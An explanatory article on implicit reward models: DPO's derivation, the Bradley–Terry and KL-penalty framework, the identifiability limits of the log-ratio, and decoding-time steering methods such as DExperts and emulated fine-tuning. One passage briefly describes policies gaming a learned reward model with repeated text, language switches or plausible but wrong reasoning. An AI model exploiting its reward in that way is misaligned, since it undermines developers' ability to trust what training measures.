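# Implicit reward models: reading a reward from two language models and using it to guide generation

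## Language models, preference tuning and reward models

An implicit reward model scores text by comparing two versions of a language model, one from before a round of training and one from after. The standard way to train a chat model to give answers that people like uses a separate network, called a reward model, to grade the answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that, under certain conditions, the grades can be computed from the language model itself. Researchers have since used such scores to steer models as they generate text and to train new ones.

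### The probability of an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. As Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, the network computes a raw score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

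A language model could answer the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" with "Eight minutes for a firm yolk" or "Until it is done". For simplicity, this example counts every word as one token and ignores the marker that ends an answer. The model might give "Until" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, then "it" 0.5, "is" 0.8 and "done" 0.5, each given the words before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the four, 0.04. The six words of the other answer might get 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, which multiply to about 0.0016.

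Products like these shrink fast, and for an answer of several hundred tokens they become awkwardly small even for a computer. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, y₁, y₂ and so on are the answer's tokens, and π is the model. The notation comes from reinforcement learning, where π stands for a policy, a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy in this sense because it defines a probability distribution over answers or, one step at a time, over next tokens. The natural log-probability of "Until it is done" is −1.61 − 0.69 − 0.22 − 0.69, or about −3.22, and that of the eight-minute answer is −6.43.

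Each token contributes to the total, and no contribution is above zero, so long answers tend to have lower totals than short ones. Probability is also a poor guide to quality. High probability means "typical, not correct", in Aboulalaâ's words, and this imaginary model makes the useless answer about 25 times as likely as the useful one.

### From demonstrations to preference pairs

After pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict web text, it may not answer questions. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if completing a quiz sheet. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to raise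 the log-probability of those answers. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, except that it usually leaves out the prompt tokens. For the egg question, someone writes the eight-minute answer, and training raises its log-probability from −6.43 towards zero.

This trains the model to imitate one answer but doesn't teach it which answers to avoid. It also needs people who can write good answers, and Lambert notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing one. Preference tuning therefore uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer a person (or, often now, another AI model) preferred. In the egg example, a labeller who sees both answers picks the one that says eight minutes. The label is only relative, so a pair can be useful for training even if both answers are right or both are wrong.

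OpenAI trained ChatGPT with largely the same method as InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that, for InstructGPT, the company hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for comparisons. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and one ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Any two of the labellers who produced the training data agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so the label for the rest depended on who judged the pair.

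### The Bradley–Terry model and the explicit reward model

Labels this noisy call for a model of preference that deals in chances. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

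Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from zero to one. If the eight-minute answer has a reward of 2 and "Until it is done" has a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and a labeller has an 82% chance of picking the eight-minute answer. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%.

Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the 82% unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to a constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. They don't show whether the egg answer should score higher than an answer about income tax. The InstructGPT team used this freedom to shift its rewards so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average reward of zero.

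The model is also limited by giving each answer a single score, which implies that if people tend to choose A over B and B over C, they must also tend to choose A over C. Lambert points out that measured preferences need not follow this rule, and if people tend to choose C over A instead, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences.

An explicit reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers usually start from the fine-tuned language model, remove the layer that produces next-token probabilities, and put in its place a small linear layer that turns the network's internal representation at the last token into one number. Training then minimises

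−log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

averaged over the preference pairs. When the network puts the eight-minute answer 1.5 points ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.20. When it puts the answer 1.5 points behind, the loss is 1.70, and the weights shift accordingly. The InstructGPT team found that its reward model overfitted when it shuffled all pairs together, and solved this by processing every pair from one prompt at once. It also settled for a reward model of 6 billion parameters, because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

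The reward model gives a single score to a finished answer. A score of 2 does not show whether it came from "eight" or "firm". Other kinds of reward model score single steps or tokens, but training them requires different labels or a different loss.

### Reward with a penalty for drift

Developers can then use the reward model to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov and colleagues explain that ordinary gradient descent cannot do this directly because generating text means picking discrete tokens, and the objective is not differentiable through those picks. The InstructGPT team used the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm on 31,000 prompts.

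Chasing the grade alone goes wrong. The reward model is an estimate, fitted to a limited range of text, and a policy under enough pressure will find texts that it overrates. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a wildly wrong answer. The standard objective therefore has a second term:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

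E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, averaged over prompts and over the answers that the policy π generates. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over answers y that π generates, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

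The term is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer, and positive otherwise. It is large when the tuned model often produces answers that the reference model would almost never produce. An answer that repeats "firm yolk" forty times might happen to get a high score from the reward model, but the reference model gives it a tiny probability, so the penalty is large if the tuned model produces it often.

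The number β scales the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose training makes the eight-minute answer 20 times as likely as before, raising its probability from 0.0016 to 0.032. The difference in log-probability is the logarithm of 20, about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, which leaves 1.7 of the reward of 2. With β at 1, the penalty is 3, which exceeds the reward, so the optimiser will produce a smaller shift. A large β therefore keeps the tuned model close to the reference model, while a small one allows larger shifts towards answers that the reward model scores highly. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the tuned model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

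Developers can't compute the divergence exactly, because that would mean summing over every possible answer. Instead, they estimate it by generating text with the tuned model, computing the text's log-probability under both models, and subtracting one from the other. The implicit reward is computed from this difference, called the log-ratio. Lambert reports that most implementations still use a KL penalty of this sort in 2026, although learning from human preferences is now only one stage of a longer training process.

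### Choosing the words

A trained model supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding turns them into text. The simplest decoding procedure is sampling, which Aboulalaâ compares to throwing a dart at a line cut into segments, one per token, each as long as the token's probability. The egg answer would begin with "Until" one time in five. Most systems adjust the probabilities before sampling. A temperature below one shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and truncation removes the least likely tokens. Truncation matters because errors accumulate. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, an answer of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the rest of the answer will build on that mistake.

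Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token instead of sampling one at random. It is fast and repeatable, but it tends to fall into loops. It can also miss the most likely complete answer, because a less likely first token is sometimes followed by very likely ones.

Beam search looks further ahead by keeping a fixed number K of partial answers. At each step it extends each one by every possible token, adds up the log-probabilities, and keeps the K answers with the highest sums. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives two to five as the usual range for K. With K = 2, and with "Until" and "Eight" as the two likeliest openings, both egg answers would remain after the first step. Because sums of log-probabilities favour short answers, implementations often divide the sum by the answer's length raised to a power, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts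 between 0.6 and 1. With a power of 1, the vague egg answer still wins, with a score of −0.80 against −1.07 for the other.

So a better search for probable text can find bland text more reliably. Beam search works well in translation, where the input largely determines the output, but Aboulalaâ notes that conversational systems have mostly abandoned it. However, beam search can replace log-probability with any score that applies to a half-finished answer.

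Best-of-N samples N complete answers from the model, grades each with an external scorer, and returns the one with the highest grade. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a separately trained reward model as the simplest scorer. The method is easy to run and robust, but it generates N full answers for every one it returns, and it can only pick from what the model produces. At a probability of 0.0016, the exact words "Eight minutes for a firm yolk" would have less than a 3% chance of appearing in 16 samples. Other wordings of the same advice would improve the odds, but *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still treats this dependence on the base model's own candidates as a fundamental limit of sampling-based methods.

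Best-of-N leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses this criterion to separate training-time alignment, which changes a model's parameters, from inference-time alignment, which steers its output during generation. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning require a lot of computation once, but add none when the model answers. Steering requires no training of the model it steers, and a user can adjust it or switch it off between prompts, but it adds computation to every answer.

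### Two models in place of a reward model

Preference tuning begins with one language model and ends with two, the reference model and the tuned one. The reward has made some answers more probable in the tuned model and others less. Rafailov and colleagues drew a bold conclusion in the subtitle of their paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Can the two models really stand in for the reward model, and can that stand-in guide generation, by the tuned model itself or by a different one? Anyone who has both models can run them over any text and subtract the reference model's log-probability from the tuned model's. Because log-probabilities add up token by token, this also works on unfinished answers. It could compare "Eight minutes" with "Until it" before either sentence was finished, provided that the difference measures what people prefer.

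## Up to 2023: How the reward formula was derived

Rafailov and colleagues based their formula on ideas older than chat models. Control theorists and economists had long tried to infer goals from behaviour. Reinforcement learning researchers had worked out how a policy changes when it is rewarded but also penalised for moving away from its starting point. The new step was to reverse that calculation and derive the reward from the changed policy.

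### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a policy or from records of someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy that collects a lot of it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could work out the costs it was minimising. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s to infer utility functions.

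Too many rewards fit the same behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and identified the size of this set, which they called degeneracy, as a key issue. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. To choose among the rewards, they used the heuristic of picking one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from worse ones.

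The ambiguity may not matter for imitation. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if it never finds that reward. But Cao and colleagues point out that predicting behaviour in a changed environment often requires the specific reward behind it. A score for grading other models' text has the same problem, because it has to work on behaviour other than the behaviour it was derived from.

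Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made progress by allowing for imperfect choices. They had GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and wanted a probability for every route a driver might take. They required the probabilities to match the drivers' average use of each kind of road and turn. Many distributions do, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. It has a simple form:

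P(route) = exp(reward of the route) / Z

Z is the sum of the exponentials over all routes. One extra point of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. On trips held out of training, the model's most likely routes matched 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

This kind of soft choice reveals more about the reward than perfect choice. If a driver at a junction takes the motorway 73% of the time and the side street 27%, the exponential form implies that the motorway's reward is one point higher. If the driver always took the motorway, we could tell only that its reward is higher, not by how much. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same point about greedy policies in general.

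Even soft choices leave some freedom, and Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much. In their setting an agent in state s picks an action a, collects a reward f(s, a), and also earns a bonus for entropy, whose size they call λ. They proved that, for any policy π that gives every action some probability and any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes π optimal with v as its value function:

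f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the states that may come next)

The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k entries, but a policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The policy therefore leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward. If the agent makes a single choice and nothing follows, γ is zero and the reward is λ log π(a | s) plus an unknown constant for each state. For a language model, the state can be the prompt and the action the whole answer, which leaves one unknown constant per prompt.

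*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) showed that a single function can represent both a policy and a reward. Many earlier methods trained the two against each other, which tended to be unstable. IQ-Learn trains only a Q-function, which estimates how much future reward follows from taking an action in a state. Exponentiating and normalising the Q-values gives the policy, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state from a Q-value gives the reward. In the paper's tests, the recovered rewards correlated strongly with the true ones. Stefano Ermon co-wrote both this paper and *Direct Preference Optimization*, in which a language model similarly represents both a policy and a reward.

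### Paying to leave the reference model

An entropy bonus pulls a policy towards choosing all actions equally often. That may suit a taxi driver at a junction, but a language model that chose all tokens equally often would produce meaningless text. The bonus must therefore be replaced by a penalty for moving away from a sensible starting policy. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this substitution as a way to include prior knowledge about the expert. In the one-step formula, the log-ratio log π(a | s) − log π_ref(a | s) then replaces log π(a | s).

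Robotics researchers had already reached a similar expression. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) wanted robots to learn from experience without discarding what earlier trials had taught them. They maximised expected reward under a fixed limit on the KL divergence between new behaviour and old data. The best new policy multiplies the old probability of each action by an exponential and then normalises. The exponent is the action's reward plus the change in expected future reward, all divided by a number η that the algorithm computes from the limit. They also noted that an action's log-probability rises by that exponent minus a baseline for the state. This is close to the later reading of the log-ratio, although they used it to update a policy rather than to recover a reward.

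Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explained that without the penalty, a language model would collapse onto the highest-scoring text, even with a flawless reward and unlimited exploration, because every other text lowers the average reward. With the penalty, training amounts to a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the ideal tuned model is the posterior. On this view, fine-tuning and decoding can approximate the same target distribution, the first by adjusting weights and the second during generation, for example by discarding unacceptable samples.

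### Solving for the tuned model

The formula for this posterior follows from the standard objective in a few lines. For one prompt x, training maximises the average, over answers y that π generates, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum and leaves the best policy unchanged:

minimise the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β

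Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move into the fraction:

minimise the average of log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator need not sum to one over all answers. Their sum is the normaliser:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing the denominator by Z(x) makes it a proper distribution, π*. To keep the expression equal, log Z(x) has to come off at the end:

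minimise KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x), where π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and β, but not on π, so training can't change it. The divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so the best policy is π*. Rafailov and colleagues credit this result to earlier work. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that act over many steps, and notes that its argument is mathematically the same as the one behind variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayesian posteriors.

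For example, suppose a model can give only three answers to the question about boiling an egg, and β is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Tuned probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Until it is done" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| "About eight minutes" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| "Eight minutes for a firm yolk" | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

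The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each entry by this sum gives the tuned probabilities. Tuning raises the average reward from 0.70 to 1.35, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.32 leaves a net score of 1.03. The reference model's net score is 0.70. Always giving the best answer would earn a reward of 2, but the KL penalty would be 1.61, leaving a net score of 0.39. The vague answer keeps a probability of 18% because removing it entirely would increase the KL penalty more than the reward.

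### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right side is the implicit reward. In the example, log Z is 1.027, and adding it to the three log-ratios recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2. Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly for a real model, because it is another sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, just the answers that are 100 tokens long would contribute about 10⁴⁷⁰ terms.

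The Bradley–Terry model gets rid of it, because it uses only the difference between two rewards. Both contain the same β log Z(x), since both answers belong to the same prompt, and subtraction removes it:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

In the example, the log-ratios of the best and worst answers differ by exactly 2, as their rewards do, so a labeller should choose the best answer about 88% of the time. The normaliser also cancels in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings.

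Rafailov and colleagues then treated the tuned model as the unknown. They took the usual loss for an explicit reward model and replaced the reward with β times the log-ratio of the model in training, π:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)])

The average of this over the preference pairs is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Minimising it fits a reward to the labels and, under the conditions of the derivation, produces the optimal policy for that reward. Training needs no separate reward model or text generation, because the answers and labels already exist. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train than reinforcement learning.

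At the start, the tuned model is a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero, the predicted preference is 50%, and the loss on each pair is 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrong the current ranking is. The weight is 0.12 if the implicit reward puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead, and 0.88 if it puts that answer 2 points behind. A simpler method that raised one probability and lowered the other without this weighting produced summaries that broke down into repeating the word "when".

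The smaller β is, the more the probabilities have to change to fit a given reward gap. With β = 1, fitting a moderate gap of 2 exactly requires the odds between the two answers to change by a factor of 7.4. With β = 0.1, the paper's usual setting, the same gap requires a log-ratio difference of 20, or a factor of about 485 million.

### What the DPO experiments measured

The paper's most controlled test used film reviews. GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, completed the opening words of a review, and a sentiment classifier provided both the preference labels and the true reward. Across 22 training runs of the competing methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores. Both methods optimise the same objective, so DPO must optimise it better.

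The team also trained models to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summary over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which were not part of either model's preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. In dialogue, DPO did about as well as best-of-N with 128 samples, using a small fraction of the computation per answer. The dialogue comparison with PPO is weak evidence, because the team used a publicly available PPO model and could not get it to beat an untuned base model.

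These results come from models of up to 6 billion parameters and concern the texts that the tuned models wrote. None of the experiments used the log-ratio to grade other texts, although the published code computes it as a by-product of the loss. DPO's success as a training method was good evidence that the loss works, but weaker evidence that the two models together grade texts well.

### What two models can and cannot reveal

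Language models are unusually well suited to inverse reinforcement learning in one respect, which is that anyone with the weights of two models can compute their probabilities directly. Someone studying taxi drivers has to estimate their policy from a limited number of trips, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the spread of estimation errors into the reward as a central difficulty. With language models, better measurement would not resolve the remaining uncertainty about the reward.

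One missing quantity is β, because only the ratio r/β enters the formula. Rewards of 0, 2 and 4 with β at 2 produce the same tuned model as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β at 1. The two models therefore give reward differences only in units of β, and converting them to the original scale requires the value of β used in training. Cao and colleagues likewise assume that the observer knows λ. Ranking answers to one prompt doesn't require β, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. But β is needed to add the implicit reward to another score or convert it to a probability of preference.

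The constant for each prompt also cannot be recovered from the models. If every reward in the example went up by 10, Z would grow by a factor of e¹⁰, cancelling the change and leaving the tuned probabilities the same. Rafailov and colleagues group rewards into classes whose members differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that all members of a class lead to the same optimal policy, so preference training can ignore the constant without affecting the result. Exactly one member of each class can be written as β times a log-ratio, the one for which Z(x) equals 1. The log-ratio therefore sets the reward level for each prompt by convention, regardless of how good the answers are.

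As a result, the log-ratio can't be used to compare the quality of answers to different prompts. Suppose that a question about poaching eggs also has three possible answers, with the same reference probabilities as before but rewards of 10, 11 and 12. The log-ratios would again be −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. The worst poaching answer, with a reward of 10, would appear worse than the best boiling answer, with a reward of 2. A developer could still compare the gaps between answers to the same prompt, and would find that the best answer leads the worst by 2 points on both prompts. But the derivation doesn't justify sorting answers to different prompts by log-ratio to keep the best.

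*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds another ambiguity, which applies to sequential decisions in general. Behaviour gives no information about rewards for events that have zero probability under the optimal policy. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so in principle every text has a log-ratio. But if a text is rare enough, the preference data will contain nothing similar, and its log-ratio will depend on how the network happens to generalise.

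### The triviality objection

A more basic reason for caution is that a tuned model is optimal for its own log-ratio, whatever its tuning consisted of. Let the tuned model π and the reference π_ref be any two language models that give every answer some probability. If the reward of an answer is β log(π / π_ref), the normaliser is the sum of π_ref × (π / π_ref) over all answers, which simplifies to the sum of π and so equals 1. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum therefore gives back π.

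In this sense, every language model with a reference is "secretly a reward model", including one tuned to write like a pirate and one whose weights somebody has altered at random. Similarly, Cao and colleagues proved that every policy is optimal for some reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that a log-ratio can express any reward, up to a constant for each prompt, but not that the log-ratio of a particular pair of models expresses a reward that anyone cares about.

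The log-ratio may not match the reward behind the training data. Suppose that labellers follow the rewards 0, 1 and 2 in the egg example, but training stops when the tuned probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The log-ratios are then −0.22, 0 and 0.41. The gaps between them are 0.22 and 0.41, whereas the gaps between the labellers' rewards are both 1. This error can't be detected from the two models alone, because the half-trained model is optimal for the reward given by its log-ratios.

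The reward that the log-ratio should reproduce depends on the training method. In reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model, it is that model's score, including its mistakes. In DPO, it is the reward that governs the labellers' choices.

### Conditions for recovering the training reward

The claim holds exactly only if the network can represent the optimum and training has reached it. The reference model must also be the right one and cover the answers in question. If the reward is supposed to be the labelers' own, their preferences must also follow the Bradley–Terry model. Work from 2024 onwards examines how the log-ratio goes wrong when one of these conditions fails.

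The optimum is hard to reach, as the large changes in odds at low β suggest. Developers often stop training when a model performs well, which may be long before the loss or the objective has settled. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that, in practice, explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches some threshold. When a run stops early, its nominal β may therefore be a poor guide to the scale of the log-ratio.

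The derivation also lets π be any distribution over answers. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) describe this as assuming a table in which the probability of every answer to every prompt can be adjusted independently. A real network has far fewer weights than such a table has entries, so changing one answer's probability also changes others. They prove that, among the rewards the network can express, DPO selects the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. This closeness depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. DPO is sure to recover the true reward only if the network can express it. Korbak and colleagues had raised a similar point about the ideal posterior, and they advise distinguishing a badly chosen target from a poor approximation to a good one. Stopping early or using too limited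 a network leads to a poor approximation.

The log-ratio should use the reference model from the KL penalty or the DPO loss. If someone subtracts the log-probabilities of the original pretrained model instead, the log-ratio will also include everything that supervised fine-tuning changed, such as a general preference for the format of a chat answer. The theorem in Rafailov and colleagues assumes that the reference model gives every answer a positive probability, but learning about an answer also requires data on similar answers. Ideally, the reference model writes the pairs that people label. In the dialogue experiments, the answers came from an unknown model, so Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a substitute reference model on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch with that model.

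The Bradley–Terry condition is an assumption about how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between having many rewards that fit the same behaviour and having the wrong theory of how rewards produce behaviour. Cancelling Z(x) resolves the ambiguity that matters for training, but it relies on the theory that the probability of each choice is a logistic function of the difference in a single reward between two responses. If labellers disagree because they want different things, or if their preferences are circular, there is no single reward for the log-ratio to recover. An explicit reward model trained with the same loss has this problem too, but it does not need a reference model or a tuned policy that has reached its optimum.

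## 2021 to 2024: Steering a large model with the difference between two small ones

A log-ratio has to meet fewer requirements to steer text than to grade it. The log-ratio comes from two models, a tuned–untuned pair. It can stand in for a human grader only if it matches the reward behind the labels, which requires several conditions to hold, but it can make a third model, the target model, behave as though it had gone through the same training as the tuned one if it just captures what that training changed. The pair can be far smaller than the target, so a developer can tune a small model with little compute and apply the change to a large one while it generates text.

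### Forerunners without a reward theory

The arithmetic is older than DPO. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted to stop GPT-2 from continuing harmless prompts with abuse. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 online comments that human annotators had marked as toxic, and another on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had. They called the first copy the anti-expert and the second the expert. At every token, their method adds the difference between the two to the logits of an ordinary GPT-2:

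new logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

α sets the strength of the steering. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so the method takes the ratio of each token's expert probability to its anti-expert probability, raises this ratio to the power α, multiplies the token's base probability by the result, and renormalises.

With α at 2, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to 13%, according to an automated classifier. Sampling from the non-toxic expert alone lowered it only to 46%, so most of the benefit came from the contrast between the two copies. Human raters saw a smaller difference. They picked the steered text as less toxic 10% more often than GPT-2's, although single continuations of harmless prompts are seldom toxic.

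The smallest GPT-2 pair removed as much toxicity as the largest, but the resulting text was somewhat less fluent. Even a pair trained on about 650 comments for three minutes on one graphics processor matched the best competing method. Liu and colleagues also steered a version of GPT-3 without access to its weights, using only the 100 token probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned at each step.

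*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) required no tuning. The method subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from those of a large model in the same family, on the theory that both repeat themselves and drift off topic in the same ways, but the small model does so more. It then uses beam search to find text for which the difference is large. Human judges preferred the result for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a common form of truncated sampling.

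Their paper also documents a weakness of all such ratios, which can be high even for tokens that both models give a negligible probability. In one example, a sensible next token was "1961", but "NetMessage" had the highest ratio. The large model gave it a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, a ratio of almost 40,000. Li and colleagues therefore considered only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the large model's most probable token. This rule also helps when the next token is obvious. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of 99%, so its log-ratio is close to zero, and without the rule a worse token would be chosen.

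### Emulated fine-tuning

In October 2023, five of the six people who had written the DPO paper gave this arithmetic an interpretation in terms of rewards. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, start from an identity: a tuned model's probability for an answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by the ratio of the two. The first factor contains what the model learned in pretraining, and the second what tuning changed. Nothing requires both factors to come from models of the same size. Emulated fine-tuning takes the first from a large untuned model and the second from a small tuned–untuned pair:

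p(next token) = p(large untuned) × [p(small tuned) / p(small untuned)] / Zₜ

Zₜ is the sum of the products over the vocabulary at position t, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose an answer to the egg question can begin with one of only three words.

| First word | Large untuned | Small untuned | Small tuned | Ratio | Large × ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
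| "Until" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.255 |
| "Eight" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.638 |
| "Boil" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.106 |

The products add up to 0.94, and dividing by this sum gives the last column. Tuning made the small model twice as likely to begin with "Eight", and the steered large model favours that word too. But it still differs from the small tuned model. It gives "Boil" a probability of 0.106 rather than 0.2, because the large model gave that word a lower probability before steering.

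The combination might be useful for a question such as where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place, but gets the city wrong. The large untuned model puts a lot of probability on the right city, but also on the year of birth, since it hasn't learned to follow the question. The small pair's ratio favours places over years, and the large model's probabilities favour the right city among those places.

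Mitchell and colleagues point out that the method applies to any tuned model, because every language model is optimal for its own log-ratio. This trivial fact undermines the log-ratio as a measure of quality, but it is an advantage here. Two of the three model families in their experiments had chat versions trained only by supervised fine-tuning on conversations with chatbots, without preference labels. The experiments can therefore show that the effects of tuning carry over between model sizes, but not that a log-ratio measures what people prefer.

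The three families were Llama-1, with models from 7 to 65 billion parameters (7B to 65B), Llama-2, from 7B to 70B, and Falcon, from 7B to 180B. The prompts were 256 everyday requests from a dialogue dataset collected by Anthropic and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 judged how likely a critical user was to find each answer satisfactory and how many factual errors it contained. The team rescaled the scores so that the small tuned model scored 0 and the large tuned model scored 1.

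Combining a large untuned model with a small pair, called up-scaling, achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factuality, averaged over families and datasets. The gain in helpfulness was smaller. The opposite combination, a small untuned model with a large pair, improved helpfulness more and factuality less. These results support the common belief that models get their knowledge mainly from pretraining, while tuning teaches them how to use it. The opposite combination is mainly of scientific interest, because anyone who can run the large tuned model has no reason to imitate it with a small one.

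The factuality scores depend heavily on GPT-4. In a check on 100 answers, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. Since GPT-4 found errors in about half of the answers, random guessing would have agreed with it about 50% of the time. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. GPT-4 may well have been the better fact-checker, but the sample is small and the researchers judged it themselves.

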